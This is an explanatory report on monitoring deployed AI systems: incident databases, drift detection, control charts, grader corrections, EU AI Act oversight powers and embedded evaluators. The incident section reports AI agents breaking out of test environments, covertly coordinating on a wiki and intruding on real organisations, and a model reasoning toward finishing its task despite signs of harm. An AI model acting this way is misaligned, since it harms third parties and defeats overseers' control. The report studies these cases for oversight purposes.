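Overseers often want to know what has gone wrong with similar systems elsewhere. Rao and colleagues list the lack of shared incident information among the main obstacles to monitoring, and report that practitioners repeatedly call for guidance on how to monitor incidents. Public databases fill part of this gap, mainly by collecting news reports, so they contain more of the dramatic failures that journalists hear about, especially at famous companies, than less noticeable ones. A rise in entries may also reflect wider use of AI or greater press interest.

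The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards that has two entries about the German wiki episode. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the episode to the spring of 2024, two years too early, and gives more than 15,000 edits. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) gives more than 18,000 messages and also includes a separate attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anyone who added up the entries would count the wiki episode twice and could miss the other attack. Both summaries are AI-generated. These two entries do not show how common such errors are, but they are a reason to check individual entries before relying on a total.

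Databases and laws also differ in what they count as an incident. The OECD entry classifies the takeover of the wiki as harm to property and disruption of a virtual community, so it counts as an incident. Hennis considers it far short of the serious harm to property that EU law requires. According to Freshfields, the Commission wants its incident reporting to match the OECD's framework where possible, but the two totals would still differ because the legal threshold is higher.

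Some harms are never recorded as incidents because no individual can see them. Suppose the assistant's description of a benefit is accurate but discouraging, and 2 per cent fewer eligible people apply. No one who was put off can know that a different wording would have changed her mind. The agency could detect the effect only by comparing groups, for example by showing two versions of the text to randomly chosen users and counting the applications from each group. Individual users can see the assistant's ordinary errors, but these are usually too small to report, so the incident file may be empty even in a month when thousands of claimants receive a wrong answer.

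Crash reports for self-driving cars are easier to turn into rates. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving these cars. The reports do not give the fleet's total mileage, but companies record it and some publish it. A fleet with 20 reportable crashes in 10 million miles has a rate of two per million miles, which an overseer can compare with the rate for another fleet or another year.

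Mileage supplies the denominator for a crash rate. The benefits agency also has a denominator, its 300,000 enquiries, but it lacks a reliable count of wrong answers. The car company is likely to know about a serious crash because it leaves damage and usually a recording from the car's sensors, while a wrong answer about an appeal leaves neither. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack both figures, because nobody knows how many failures they miss or how often people used the systems involved.

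Crash rates also depend on driving conditions and on which crashes get reported. A million miles on quiet suburban roads in dry weather is an easier test than a million miles in a snowy city centre. Human drivers often fail to report minor collisions, while a company with a reporting duty must disclose them, so comparing all crashes can make automated cars look worse than they are. Comparisons of severe crashes are more reliable, because few of those go unreported, whether the car is automated or not.

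### Anthropic's search of its own tests

An organisation can find incidents by searching its own records without waiting for a complaint, as Anthropic's review of its security tests shows. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Two days later Anthropic began to check whether its own Claude models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first results, three incidents in which models entered the systems of real organisations during exercises that asked them to break into fictional ones. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

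Nobody had reported these incidents, so a count of reported incidents would have been zero until the search began. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic's own checks had also missed the incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had monitored some high-risk tests closely, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of the records afterwards.

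The findings then changed considerably in six weeks.

| | Report of 30 July | Assessment in September |
|---|---|---|
| Records searched | 141,006 test runs | About 481 million transcripts |
| Incidents found | Three, in six runs | Four, in seven runs |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Main explanation | An operational failure: the models believed the real systems were part of the exercise | The same configuration error, plus misaligned behaviour by the models |

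The fourth incident came to light in August, while Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator. The July search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, and it had missed a set of them. Anthropic then ran a much wider search, first scanning for signs of internet access and then having Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged. Anthropic reports that this search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

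That result is reassuring, but four incidents is a small sample for judging a search. A search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time, if each detection were independent. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like before it started. A stricter check would be to hide invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

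The transcripts were good evidence of what the models had done. Anthropic could use them to count and date the runs, identify the organisations affected and trace the open connection. In one incident, a model published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. The company still had to correct its account on 10 September to say that the package had been available for less than an hour rather than about 90 minutes, and that another model had entered one neighbouring system rather than several.

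Establishing why the models had acted as they did was much harder. In July Anthropic relied largely on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September it had acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's statements.

Further experiments had changed Anthropic's view. For the most serious incident, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the model involved, Claude Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 per cent of these items to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in its reasoning in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic also replayed parts of the transcript with changes. At one point, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said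 it was real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead with its plan about as often as before. When the text stated outright that the model was dealing with a live system on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route.

Anthropic concluded from this that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured finishing its task, and had been reckless about possible harm. The replays are the stronger evidence because they compare the same model under different conditions. But they only imitated the original events, and language models did much of the scoring. Anthropic could not check every score by hand, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the results meant. Anthropic found no single root cause, and it examined the fourth incident less closely than the others.

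The records cannot show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, while seven out of 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. The first figure covers security tests in which a model could have reached the internet, and the second includes very many records from unrelated tasks. Four of the runs came from the same exercise, so they are not independent. In all seven, the models had been told to attack something and were running without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products.

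Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercise to study the behaviour more systematically. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 and 33 per cent for two newer models. The difference suggests that the newer models are less likely to behave this way. The percentages do not estimate how often this would happen in real use, because the program running the simulation was set up to provoke misbehaviour and Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise outside it.

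All of these findings come from the company whose models caused the incidents. Anthropic has released a transcript of the most serious incident, so outsiders can examine its interpretation of that case. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. This wider access matters because an investigator who sees only the cases a company has found cannot tell how many it missed.

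## Continuous monitoring and the detection of change

Unlike incident records, continuous monitoring may alert the benefits agency to a decline before anyone complains. How likely this is depends on what has changed and how common the failure is.

### What can change

The questions claimants ask may change. If the government announces a rise in housing support, more claimants will ask about it. If the assistant is weaker on that topic than on others, its overall error rate will go up even though it handles each kind of question as well as before. Statisticians call a change in inputs covariate drift. The agency can detect it without knowing any correct answers, for example by counting the questions that mention rent.

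The correct answers can change while the questions stay the same, which is called concept drift. This happened when the time limit for appeals fell from three months to one month on 1 September. Claimants asked about deadlines in the same words as in August, and the assistant gave them the same reply, which was now wrong. Nothing in the questions or replies showed that the limit had changed.

The system itself may also change, because the provider updates the model or somebody edits its instructions. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, reviewed 74 studies and surveyed 128 practitioners about what an audit should cover when a system has to cope with changing conditions. Their review found that earlier evidence may no longer represent the current system because of changes in the data, the model and the conditions of use. The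 practitioners added a requirement about components that outsiders control, which would include a rented model.

The agency can detect this kind of change by logging version numbers and asking the assistant the same questions every day, as Full Fact did with its 22 questions. Because the questions are fixed, a lasting shift in the replies must come from the system or the documents it searches.

| What changes | Example | Visible without ground truth? |
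|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More questions about housing support | Yes |
| Relation between inputs and correct outputs | A new time limit for appeals | No, if questions and replies look the same as before |
| The system | The provider updates the model | Yes, but not whether the answers are better or worse |

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) points out that prediction drift, a change in the mix of a system's outputs, does not by itself show that performance has worsened. For example, the assistant might start to mention appeals twice as often only because the agency has turned down more claims.

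### When the right answers arrive late

Staff can check the assistant's reply to a benefits question immediately, if the agency pays for their time, because the correct answer already exists. Many other systems make predictions that nobody can check for months. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait a blind period. For card fraud, it lasts days or weeks, until customers report payments they did not make. It can last months or years for a medical prognosis.

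*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tests how delays in learning outcomes affect a performance alarm. The simulated system handled 300 cases a day, and the alarm went off when its precision, the share of flagged cases that it had flagged correctly, dropped by more than 5 per cent. When outcomes were known immediately, the alarm went off shortly after the decline began. With delays of months to years, which the paper considers realistic in mental health, it never went off during the simulation. Monitoring the inputs, by comparing 22 features of the cases with their earlier values, did not help either. It produced occasional alerts before anything had changed, and these were unrelated to the size of the later drift.

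Until outcomes arrive, overseers can use proxies, which are measurements that tend to move with the error rate. Solozobov describes seven kinds:

- the distribution of the system's scores
- the distribution of its inputs
- its confidence
- disagreement between several models
- signs from daily operations, such as complaints and staff overrides
- the outcomes that arrive first
- approximate labels from another source, such as a set of rules.

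A model's confidence indicates its accuracy only while the two match. An assistant that relies on an old guidance page will be just as confident on 2 September, after the rule change, as it was on 31 August. Solozobov warns that estimates based on confidence are usually too high after concept drift. Early outcomes can also mislead. Claimants who appeal within a month meet the new deadline whatever the assistant told them, so the first appeals after the change would look normal. Late appeals would not begin to appear until October.

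Solozobov tested the first three proxies on about 590,000 online payments, adding artificial drift and hiding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. Together, the proxies detected the drift in every period when the inputs had changed, but never when only the relation between inputs and fraud had changed. The failure is the more general result, because no monitor can detect a change that doesn't affect anything it measures. The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence about real use, because the test used artificial changes, one dataset and a deliberately simple model.

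*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes tests that estimate how much shifts in production have reduced a model's performance, and how much of the loss each possible repair would recover. These tests do not need current outcomes, but they do require that someone has already observed the shifts. For concept drift, Solozobov concludes that overseers have to check against ground truth from time to time. Because the agency knows when benefit rules change, it can also take the cheaper step of having staff test the affected questions that day.

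### A control chart

Staff at the agency check about 500 randomly chosen answers a week, or 2,000 a month. At the usual rate of 1 in 100, they should find about 20 ordinary errors, but the count will vary by chance. A control chart, a method from factory quality control, plots each month's count against a limit that chance will rarely exceed. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the expected count. With n answers and an error rate of p, this is

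limit = np + 3√(np(1 − p))

For 2,000 answers and an error rate of 1 per cent, the standard deviation is about 4.4 and the limit is about 33. The agency therefore investigates if staff find 34 or more errors. For serious errors, the same formula gives a limit of about 1.5, so two would trigger an alarm.

| Kind of error | True rate | Expected in 2,000 answers | Chance of an alarm in a given month |
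|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 per cent (usual) | 20 | 0.3 per cent |
| Ordinary | 1.3 per cent | 26 | 7 per cent |
| Ordinary | 2 per cent | 40 | 85 per cent |
| Serious | 1 in 10,000 (tolerated) | 0.2 | 2 per cent |
| Serious | 2 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 6 per cent |

The chart will probably catch a doubling of ordinary errors in the first month, and has about a 98 per cent chance of catching it within two. A one-third rise in ordinary errors will usually go unnoticed for about a year. A doubling of serious errors could go unnoticed for even longer, because most samples will contain none whether or not the rate has doubled. To chart serious errors as reliably as ordinary ones, staff would have to check 200,000 answers a month, two-thirds of everything the assistant writes.

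A larger jump is easier to detect. When 240 replies in September gave the old time limit, serious errors rose to at least eight times the tolerated rate, and a sample of 2,000 had roughly an even chance of containing two of them. But staff checking the sample would have recognised these errors only if they knew the new rule.

If the agency sets the expected level from a single month, chance can make it too high. Suppose staff happen to find 28 errors that month instead of the usual 20. The limit is then about 44, and the chart will miss a doubling of the true rate in about seven months out of ten. An expected level based on several months is safer, provided the assistant did not change during them.

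### Checking more often

The agency may want to check the figures every day rather than wait a month for each result, but testing more often causes more false alarms. If a test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm is run on independent data each month, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is 46 per cent. If the agency instead adds new answers to a running total and tests the total each time, the risk grows more slowly because successive results overlap. It still reaches about 19 per cent after ten evenly spaced tests, and keeps growing for as long as the agency keeps testing.

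The three-standard-deviation limit partly allows for this, with one false alarm in about 400 monthly comparisons. But an agency that charts 20 topics separately every day makes 7,300 comparisons a year. Rao and colleagues list the best monitoring interval among the field's open questions.

Statisticians have developed sequential tests whose guarantee holds however often somebody looks. One version keeps a running score, which starts at 1. After each checked answer, the agency multiplies the score by the likelihood ratio of the rate it fears to the rate it expects. If it fears 2 per cent and expects 1 per cent, an error multiplies the score by 2, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. When the true rate is 1 per cent, the average multiplier is

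0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the score will ever reach 20 to at most 1 in 20. The agency can look after every answer, raise the alarm at 20, and still have no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the chart.

If the error rate is 2 per cent from the start, the score will reach 20 after roughly 800 answers, or about 12 days of checking. A later decline takes longer to detect, because the score falls while the assistant works well. After a month with the expected 20 errors in 2,000 answers, the score is down to 0.002. If the error rate then doubled, the score would take more than another month to reach 20.

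A related method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, avoids this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. It reacts faster to late changes, but it will eventually give a false alarm even if nothing changes, so its designer has to choose an acceptable average time between false alarms. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites several uses of CUSUM methods to monitor medical AI.

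Sequential tests are still uncommon in this kind of oversight. Solozobov considers them the right basis for monitoring during a blind period, but he used fixed thresholds in his own experiment because it remains unclear how to set up a sequential test for several proxies at once. Sequential tests also cannot make up for a shortage of data. If serious errors occurred at twice the tolerated rate, the agency's staff would have to check about 78,000 answers before the score reached 20, which would take them more than three years.

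### Alarms about rare errors

The agency could have an automated grader read all 300,000 answers each month. Suppose the assistant makes 30 serious errors, the grader catches 90 per cent of them, and it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other answers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Other answers | about 3,000 | about 296,970 | 299,970 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged answers contains a serious error. The grader judges about 99 per cent of all answers correctly, but serious errors are so rare that the answers it wrongly flags far outnumber them. For at least half of the flagged answers to contain a serious error, the grader could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 11,000 of the answers without one.

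The total number of alarms is therefore almost useless as a measure of serious errors. If serious errors doubled from 30 to 60, the grader would catch 54 of them and the total would rise by about 27. Chance alone often moves a count of 3,000 by 50 or more.

The alarms are still useful if staff read them. A random selection of 3,000 answers would contain 0.3 serious errors on average, while the flagged ones contain 27. Once staff have confirmed which alarms are real, the agency can plot the number of real ones on a control chart with a limit of about 43. If serious errors doubled, the number would exceed that limit in the first month more than 90 per cent of the time. Staff would have to read some 200,000 random answers to get the same warning that they get from about 3,000 flagged ones.

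This works only if the grader keeps catching about the same share of serious errors. If the time limit for appeals changes and the grader is not updated, it will pass every answer that gives the old limit, and the count of confirmed errors will not rise. This is another reason for staff to check some of the answers it passes.

### Correcting an automated grader's count

For ordinary errors, the agency may want a monthly rate without reading every flagged answer. Suppose another grader flags 3 per cent of all answers for such errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that such a raw figure is generally biased, because it leaves out errors the grader missed and includes good answers it flagged.

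To correct it, the agency needs a sample of answers that both the grader and its own staff have marked. The sample gives the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of real errors it flags, and its specificity, the share of good answers it leaves alone. If the true error rate is r, then

share flagged = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for r, which gives a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

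r = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent flags 3 per cent of answers, the estimated true error rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1 per cent. In 10,000 answers, there would be about 114 errors. The grader would flag about 102 of these and 198 good answers, so nearly two-thirds of its 300 flags would be mistaken.

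The corrected figure is only as reliable as the sample used to calculate it. If the staff marked 1,000 answers as good and the grader had flagged 20 of them, the 95 per cent interval for its rate of false flags runs from about 1.2 to 3.1 per cent. The corrected error rate is 2 per cent at the lower end of that interval and slightly below zero, which is impossible, at the upper end. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to systems that recommend films and other products. On the film data, where only three labels were available to estimate the specificity, three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

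In the same study, the grader made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. These errors partly cancelled out, so a raw count can be nearly right even when the grader is often wrong. People also entered their labels on a form that displayed the grader's verdict, which may have influenced them. The agency should hide the verdict from its staff until they have marked the answer, because the correction treats their marks as correct.

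A larger sample would narrow the interval, but if staff mark 10,000 new answers every month, they can count the errors directly and hardly need the grader. The correction saves work mainly when the agency marks one sample and reuses the resulting sensitivity and specificity for many months, which is risky because both can drift.

| What happens | Share flagged | Error rate after correction with the old figures | True error rate |
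|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 3.0 per cent | 1.1 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
| Specificity falls from 98 to 97 per cent | 4.0 per cent | 2.3 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
| Errors double and sensitivity falls from 90 to 45 per cent | 3.0 per cent | 1.1 per cent | 2.3 per cent |

If the grader's specificity falls by one percentage point, the result looks the same as a doubling of errors. A real doubling can go undetected if the grader tends to miss the new kind of error, which might happen after a change in the rules.

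A change of model can have the same effect, because one model's mistakes may be easier for a grader to spot than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a grader's quality by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags good and bad answers equally often. The agency's grader has a J of 0.88. The correction divides by J, so any error in the assumed sensitivity or specificity has a larger effect when J is small.

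Fiedler had two language models grade the answers of two smaller ones to exam questions in mathematics and biology. One grader's J, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.40 for the first model and 0.52 for the second in mathematics. In biology it was 0.38 for the second model but only 0.09 for the first, whose right and wrong answers the grader could hardly distinguish. Correcting the grades with one set of figures for both models could then reverse the comparison, and in one case it gave a confidently negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. In simulations with a weak grader and a large difference in J between the models, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw counts.

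The models in this experiment are small, and a stronger grader would have a higher J. But even with a good grader, it is hard to avoid assuming that error rates measured on one sample carry over to other data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a program to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, and estimated the program's sensitivity from 70 pairs of comments and its specificity from 94. The study then applied these figures to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of comments by two human reviewers, which the marked sample did not include. The paper calls the assumption that the error rates carry over "plausible but untested".

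Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, was more stable. It starts from the error rate that people find in a fresh sample from the current system and uses the grader only to adjust for chance differences between the sample and the full set of answers. Say the agency's staff find errors in 1.2 per cent of the month's 2,000 sampled answers. The grader flags 3.3 per cent of the same answers, but only 3.0 per cent of all 300,000. The sample was probably a little worse than average, so the agency subtracts part of the 0.3-point difference. With a grader of this quality, the best share is about a third, which lowers the estimate to 1.1 per cent.

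The gain is modest, equivalent to marking about 40 per cent more answers. If the grader gets worse, the estimate mostly becomes less precise and does not become biased, because it uses this month's human marks. The agency already has staff who check 2,000 random answers a month, so this method would suit it better than an old correction.

### Declines in medical systems

Hospitals have some of the best records for studying declines in AI performance, because they eventually learn what happened to many of their patients. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use in different clinical fields at one large healthcare organisation. It used patient data, known outcomes and technical records to compare each system's later behaviour with its performance when the organisation first validated it.

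None of the four kept its original performance. The most consistent change was in calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. If a system gives a group of patients a 20 per cent risk of a complication, about 20 in 100 of them should have it. A system can lose calibration and still rank patients correctly, so a hospital that checks only whether sicker patients get higher scores would miss the problem. A doctor who treats everyone above a fixed risk would then treat too many or too few patients.

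Kopanitsa worked from past records, so the study shows that monitoring could have found these declines, not that alarms went off at the time. It covered only four systems at one organisation, so it also cannot show how common such declines are. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, reports a milder example. Over 19 weeks of use, a system for diagnosing COVID-19 had about a 70 per cent chance of ranking a random patient with the disease above one without it. The figure varied between 66 and 74 per cent in different parts of that period. Without knowing how many patients were in each part, a reader cannot tell whether this variation was due to chance.

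Many hospitals would not notice either kind of change. According to the same review, 58.1 per cent of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those did not look for drift continuously. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) also note in *State of the AI* that they found few practical reports on monitoring tools like the 17 in-house medical imaging algorithms that the Mayo Clinic has put into use since 2019.

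Automation can remove the comparison that monitoring relies on. While radiologists read every chest X-ray, a hospital can compare their reports with the program's. If the program reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, the hospital can no longer make that comparison for them. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that the program calls normal. It expects that reports of harm will not be enough, because people report few of the problems they have with medical devices. The benefits agency's monthly sample serves the same purpose now that officials do not see most of the answers.

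### The monitoring plan in EU law

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to set up and document a post-market monitoring system that is proportionate to the technology and its risks. The provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that it can evaluate whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include accuracy and robustness. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems.

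The provider must base its monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. Companies whose products already need a monitoring plan under certain other EU laws can add the AI elements to that plan if the protection is equivalent.

The Act originally required the European Commission to lay down a detailed template for the plan by 2 February 2026. To give providers more flexibility, the European Union has since replaced that obligation with one to publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The amending law, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, also postponed the requirements that the monitoring is meant to check. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

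Article 72 does not set a sample size, an interval between checks or a limit for alarms. A plan could therefore meet the formal requirements and still miss a doubling of serious errors. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* divides monitoring into six stages, which a provider can use to make its plan specific. For the benefits assistant, the entries might be as follows.

| Stage | Entry in the plan |
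|---|---|
| Define | Expected rate of ordinary errors: 1 in 100. Tolerated rate of serious errors: 1 in 10,000 |
| Observe | Staff mark 2,000 random answers a month before they see the grader's verdict; the grader reads all answers; the log records every change of version |
| Detect | Alarm at 34 ordinary errors in the sample, or at 43 confirmed serious errors among the flagged answers |
| Notify | A named official and the provider hear of an alarm the same day |
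| Analyse | Staff sort the errors by topic, model version and guidance page |
| Respond | The agency corrects the page, returns to the previous version, or stops the assistant from answering on that topic |

Article 72 places the duty on the provider, but most of the information in this plan would come from the agency, which has the conversations and the staff who know the rules. The article mentions data that deployers "may" provide, so a provider that depends on that data should secure it by contract.

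## Who can demand the evidence, and from whom

A monitoring plan is useful only if the people responsible for it can get the data. For a high-risk system, EU law makes the provider responsible for monitoring, but the conversations are often stored on the deployer's computers. An overseer in either organisation, or outside both, needs to know whether she can have evidence created, whether she can see it, and whether she can act on it.

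Having evidence created can mean ordering a test, adding a field to the log or assigning staff to mark answers. The benefits agency can tell its staff to mark 2,000 answers a month, but it may need the provider's help to record which version of the model wrote each reply. Seeing evidence means being able to examine the record itself, in enough detail to check someone else's conclusion. Acting on it means changing, restricting or stopping the system, or making its operator do so.

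A person or organisation can hold one of these powers without the others. The head of the benefits service can switch the assistant off even if the provider has never shown her a test result. A claimant can use data protection law to get a copy of her own conversation, but she can't order a test or have the assistant withdrawn. A contractor that analyses the logs may see every enquiry but have no say in what the agency does about them.

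The power to require someone to create evidence is most valuable before the system goes live, because a later order cannot produce records the software never saved.

### What provider and deployer owe each other

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must give the deployer instructions for use, including the level of accuracy found in testing. The deployer must monitor the system according to those instructions and tell the provider about risks and serious incidents. But the agency, as deployer, would have no general right to the 30,000 test answers behind the accuracy figure, and the provider would have no general right to conversations in which claimants describe their debts and illnesses.

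The two organisations therefore have to settle most of this in their contract. The agency needs the full test report, notice of every change, and access to a new model before release so that it can run past enquiries through it. The provider needs the agency's marked answers, with names and reference numbers replaced by codes. If the provider rents the underlying model from a third company, it needs similar promises from that company to be able to keep its own.

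### What public authorities can obtain

National market surveillance authorities check that products on the EU market follow the rules. For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act gives them access to three kinds of material:

- Documentation and data: full access to the provider's documentation and to its training, validation and test data, as far as the authority's task requires. This can include remote access.
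- Logs: on a reasoned request, the automatic logs that the provider controls. Deployers must also cooperate with the authorities.
- Source code: only if the authority needs it to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and only after checks based on the documentation and data have proved insufficient or left nothing more to try.

An authority that finds that a system breaks the rules can order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the documents do not show whether a system has infringed fundamental rights, a body such as an equality authority can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. Otherwise, the investigation would depend on the tests the provider chose to run.

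The EU has postponed the requirements that these powers help enforce, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as assessing people's eligibility for public benefits, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a provider does not have to prepare the documentation that an authority would ask for. Even after those dates, the assistant might not count as high-risk, so the benefits agency should not rely on a regulator to get the evidence for it.

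The European Commission has the main powers over general-purpose models, such as the one the assistant runs on. It can request documents, run its own evaluation if the documents are insufficient, and call on the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider that refuses.

The US state of Illinois will require large developers of frontier models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such duty in a state law. Because the duty falls on developers, it would not cover the benefits agency, but it could cover the company that built the agency's model. A deployer would still have to find out how much of the auditor's report it may read and whether the audit covered the version of the model it uses.

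### What an internal audit team can ask for

An internal audit team works for the organisation it checks but reports directly to the board, so the managers it examines should not control its findings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the information such a team might request into four kinds. The table applies them to the old guidance page that gave the wrong time limit for appeals.

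| Kind of information | Examples | What it could reveal about the wrong time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Governance frameworks, safety policies, organisation charts | Who was responsible for keeping the guidance current |
| Procedural | Internal reports, system documentation, designs of controls | How new pages were supposed to reach the search software |
| Operational | Staff interviews, incident records, results of internal tests | Whether anyone checked the page on 1 September, and what the man's complaint led to |
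| Technical | Model evaluations, logs, monitoring systems, code | Which page the assistant used, and how many other claimants received the same answer |

Incident records are operational information, logs and monitoring are technical information, and test results can be either. An audit team that receives only structural and procedural information will therefore see none of the four. It might find a sensible procedure for updating guidance and report that all was well, missing a failure that appears only in the records of what happened.

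Every additional person with technical access to a company's code or unreleased models adds to the risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues discuss several ways to limit that risk, including different levels of access for different auditors, a controlled room for sensitive material, and access that expires after a set time. A company can also have its own head of audit work with outside specialists, and show the most sensitive material only to its employees.

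The paper also compares how long an audit's findings stay current. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because the model changes and attackers find new methods. Findings about logging, access controls and monitoring last longer, and findings about who may stop a release last longest. According to the paper, major releases come roughly every 110 days. A yearly audit, like the one Illinois will require, could therefore produce lasting findings about a company's controls, but its results for a particular model might soon describe an old version.

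Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign responsibility for checking whether they manage systemic risks adequately, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. As Gomez and colleagues explain, the code lets each company decide who does the checking, so an in-house team can be enough. The results reach people who can stop a release, but outsiders learn little unless the company publishes them. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks of frontier developers yet covered the companies' governance as well as particular models and security controls.

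### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because incidents such as the intrusion at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. Testing the finished model also cannot show whether the company's monitoring covers all employee use of it. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as staff.

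In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and committed Anthropic to doing so. The following month, six METR employees began work in Anthropic's offices. They have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish without a veto from Anthropic, though the company can require some redactions.

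OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower, as MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out. The agreements are with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the laboratory's access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares three of the arrangements.

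| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six people; ongoing | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff | Six people for four months |
| What they see | Internal tools and non-public data, with employee-like access | A few models, at least one of them internal; raw reasoning; selected tests; many past transcripts; safety documents | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data; test results; monitoring systems; researchers |
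| Redaction | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | METR decides; no veto | Transluce controls its report, but cannot publish results on internal-only models | Apollo will publish two reports |
| What they can disclose about limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions and other limits affected the conclusions |

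*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of its other two agreements, with METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than to oversight.

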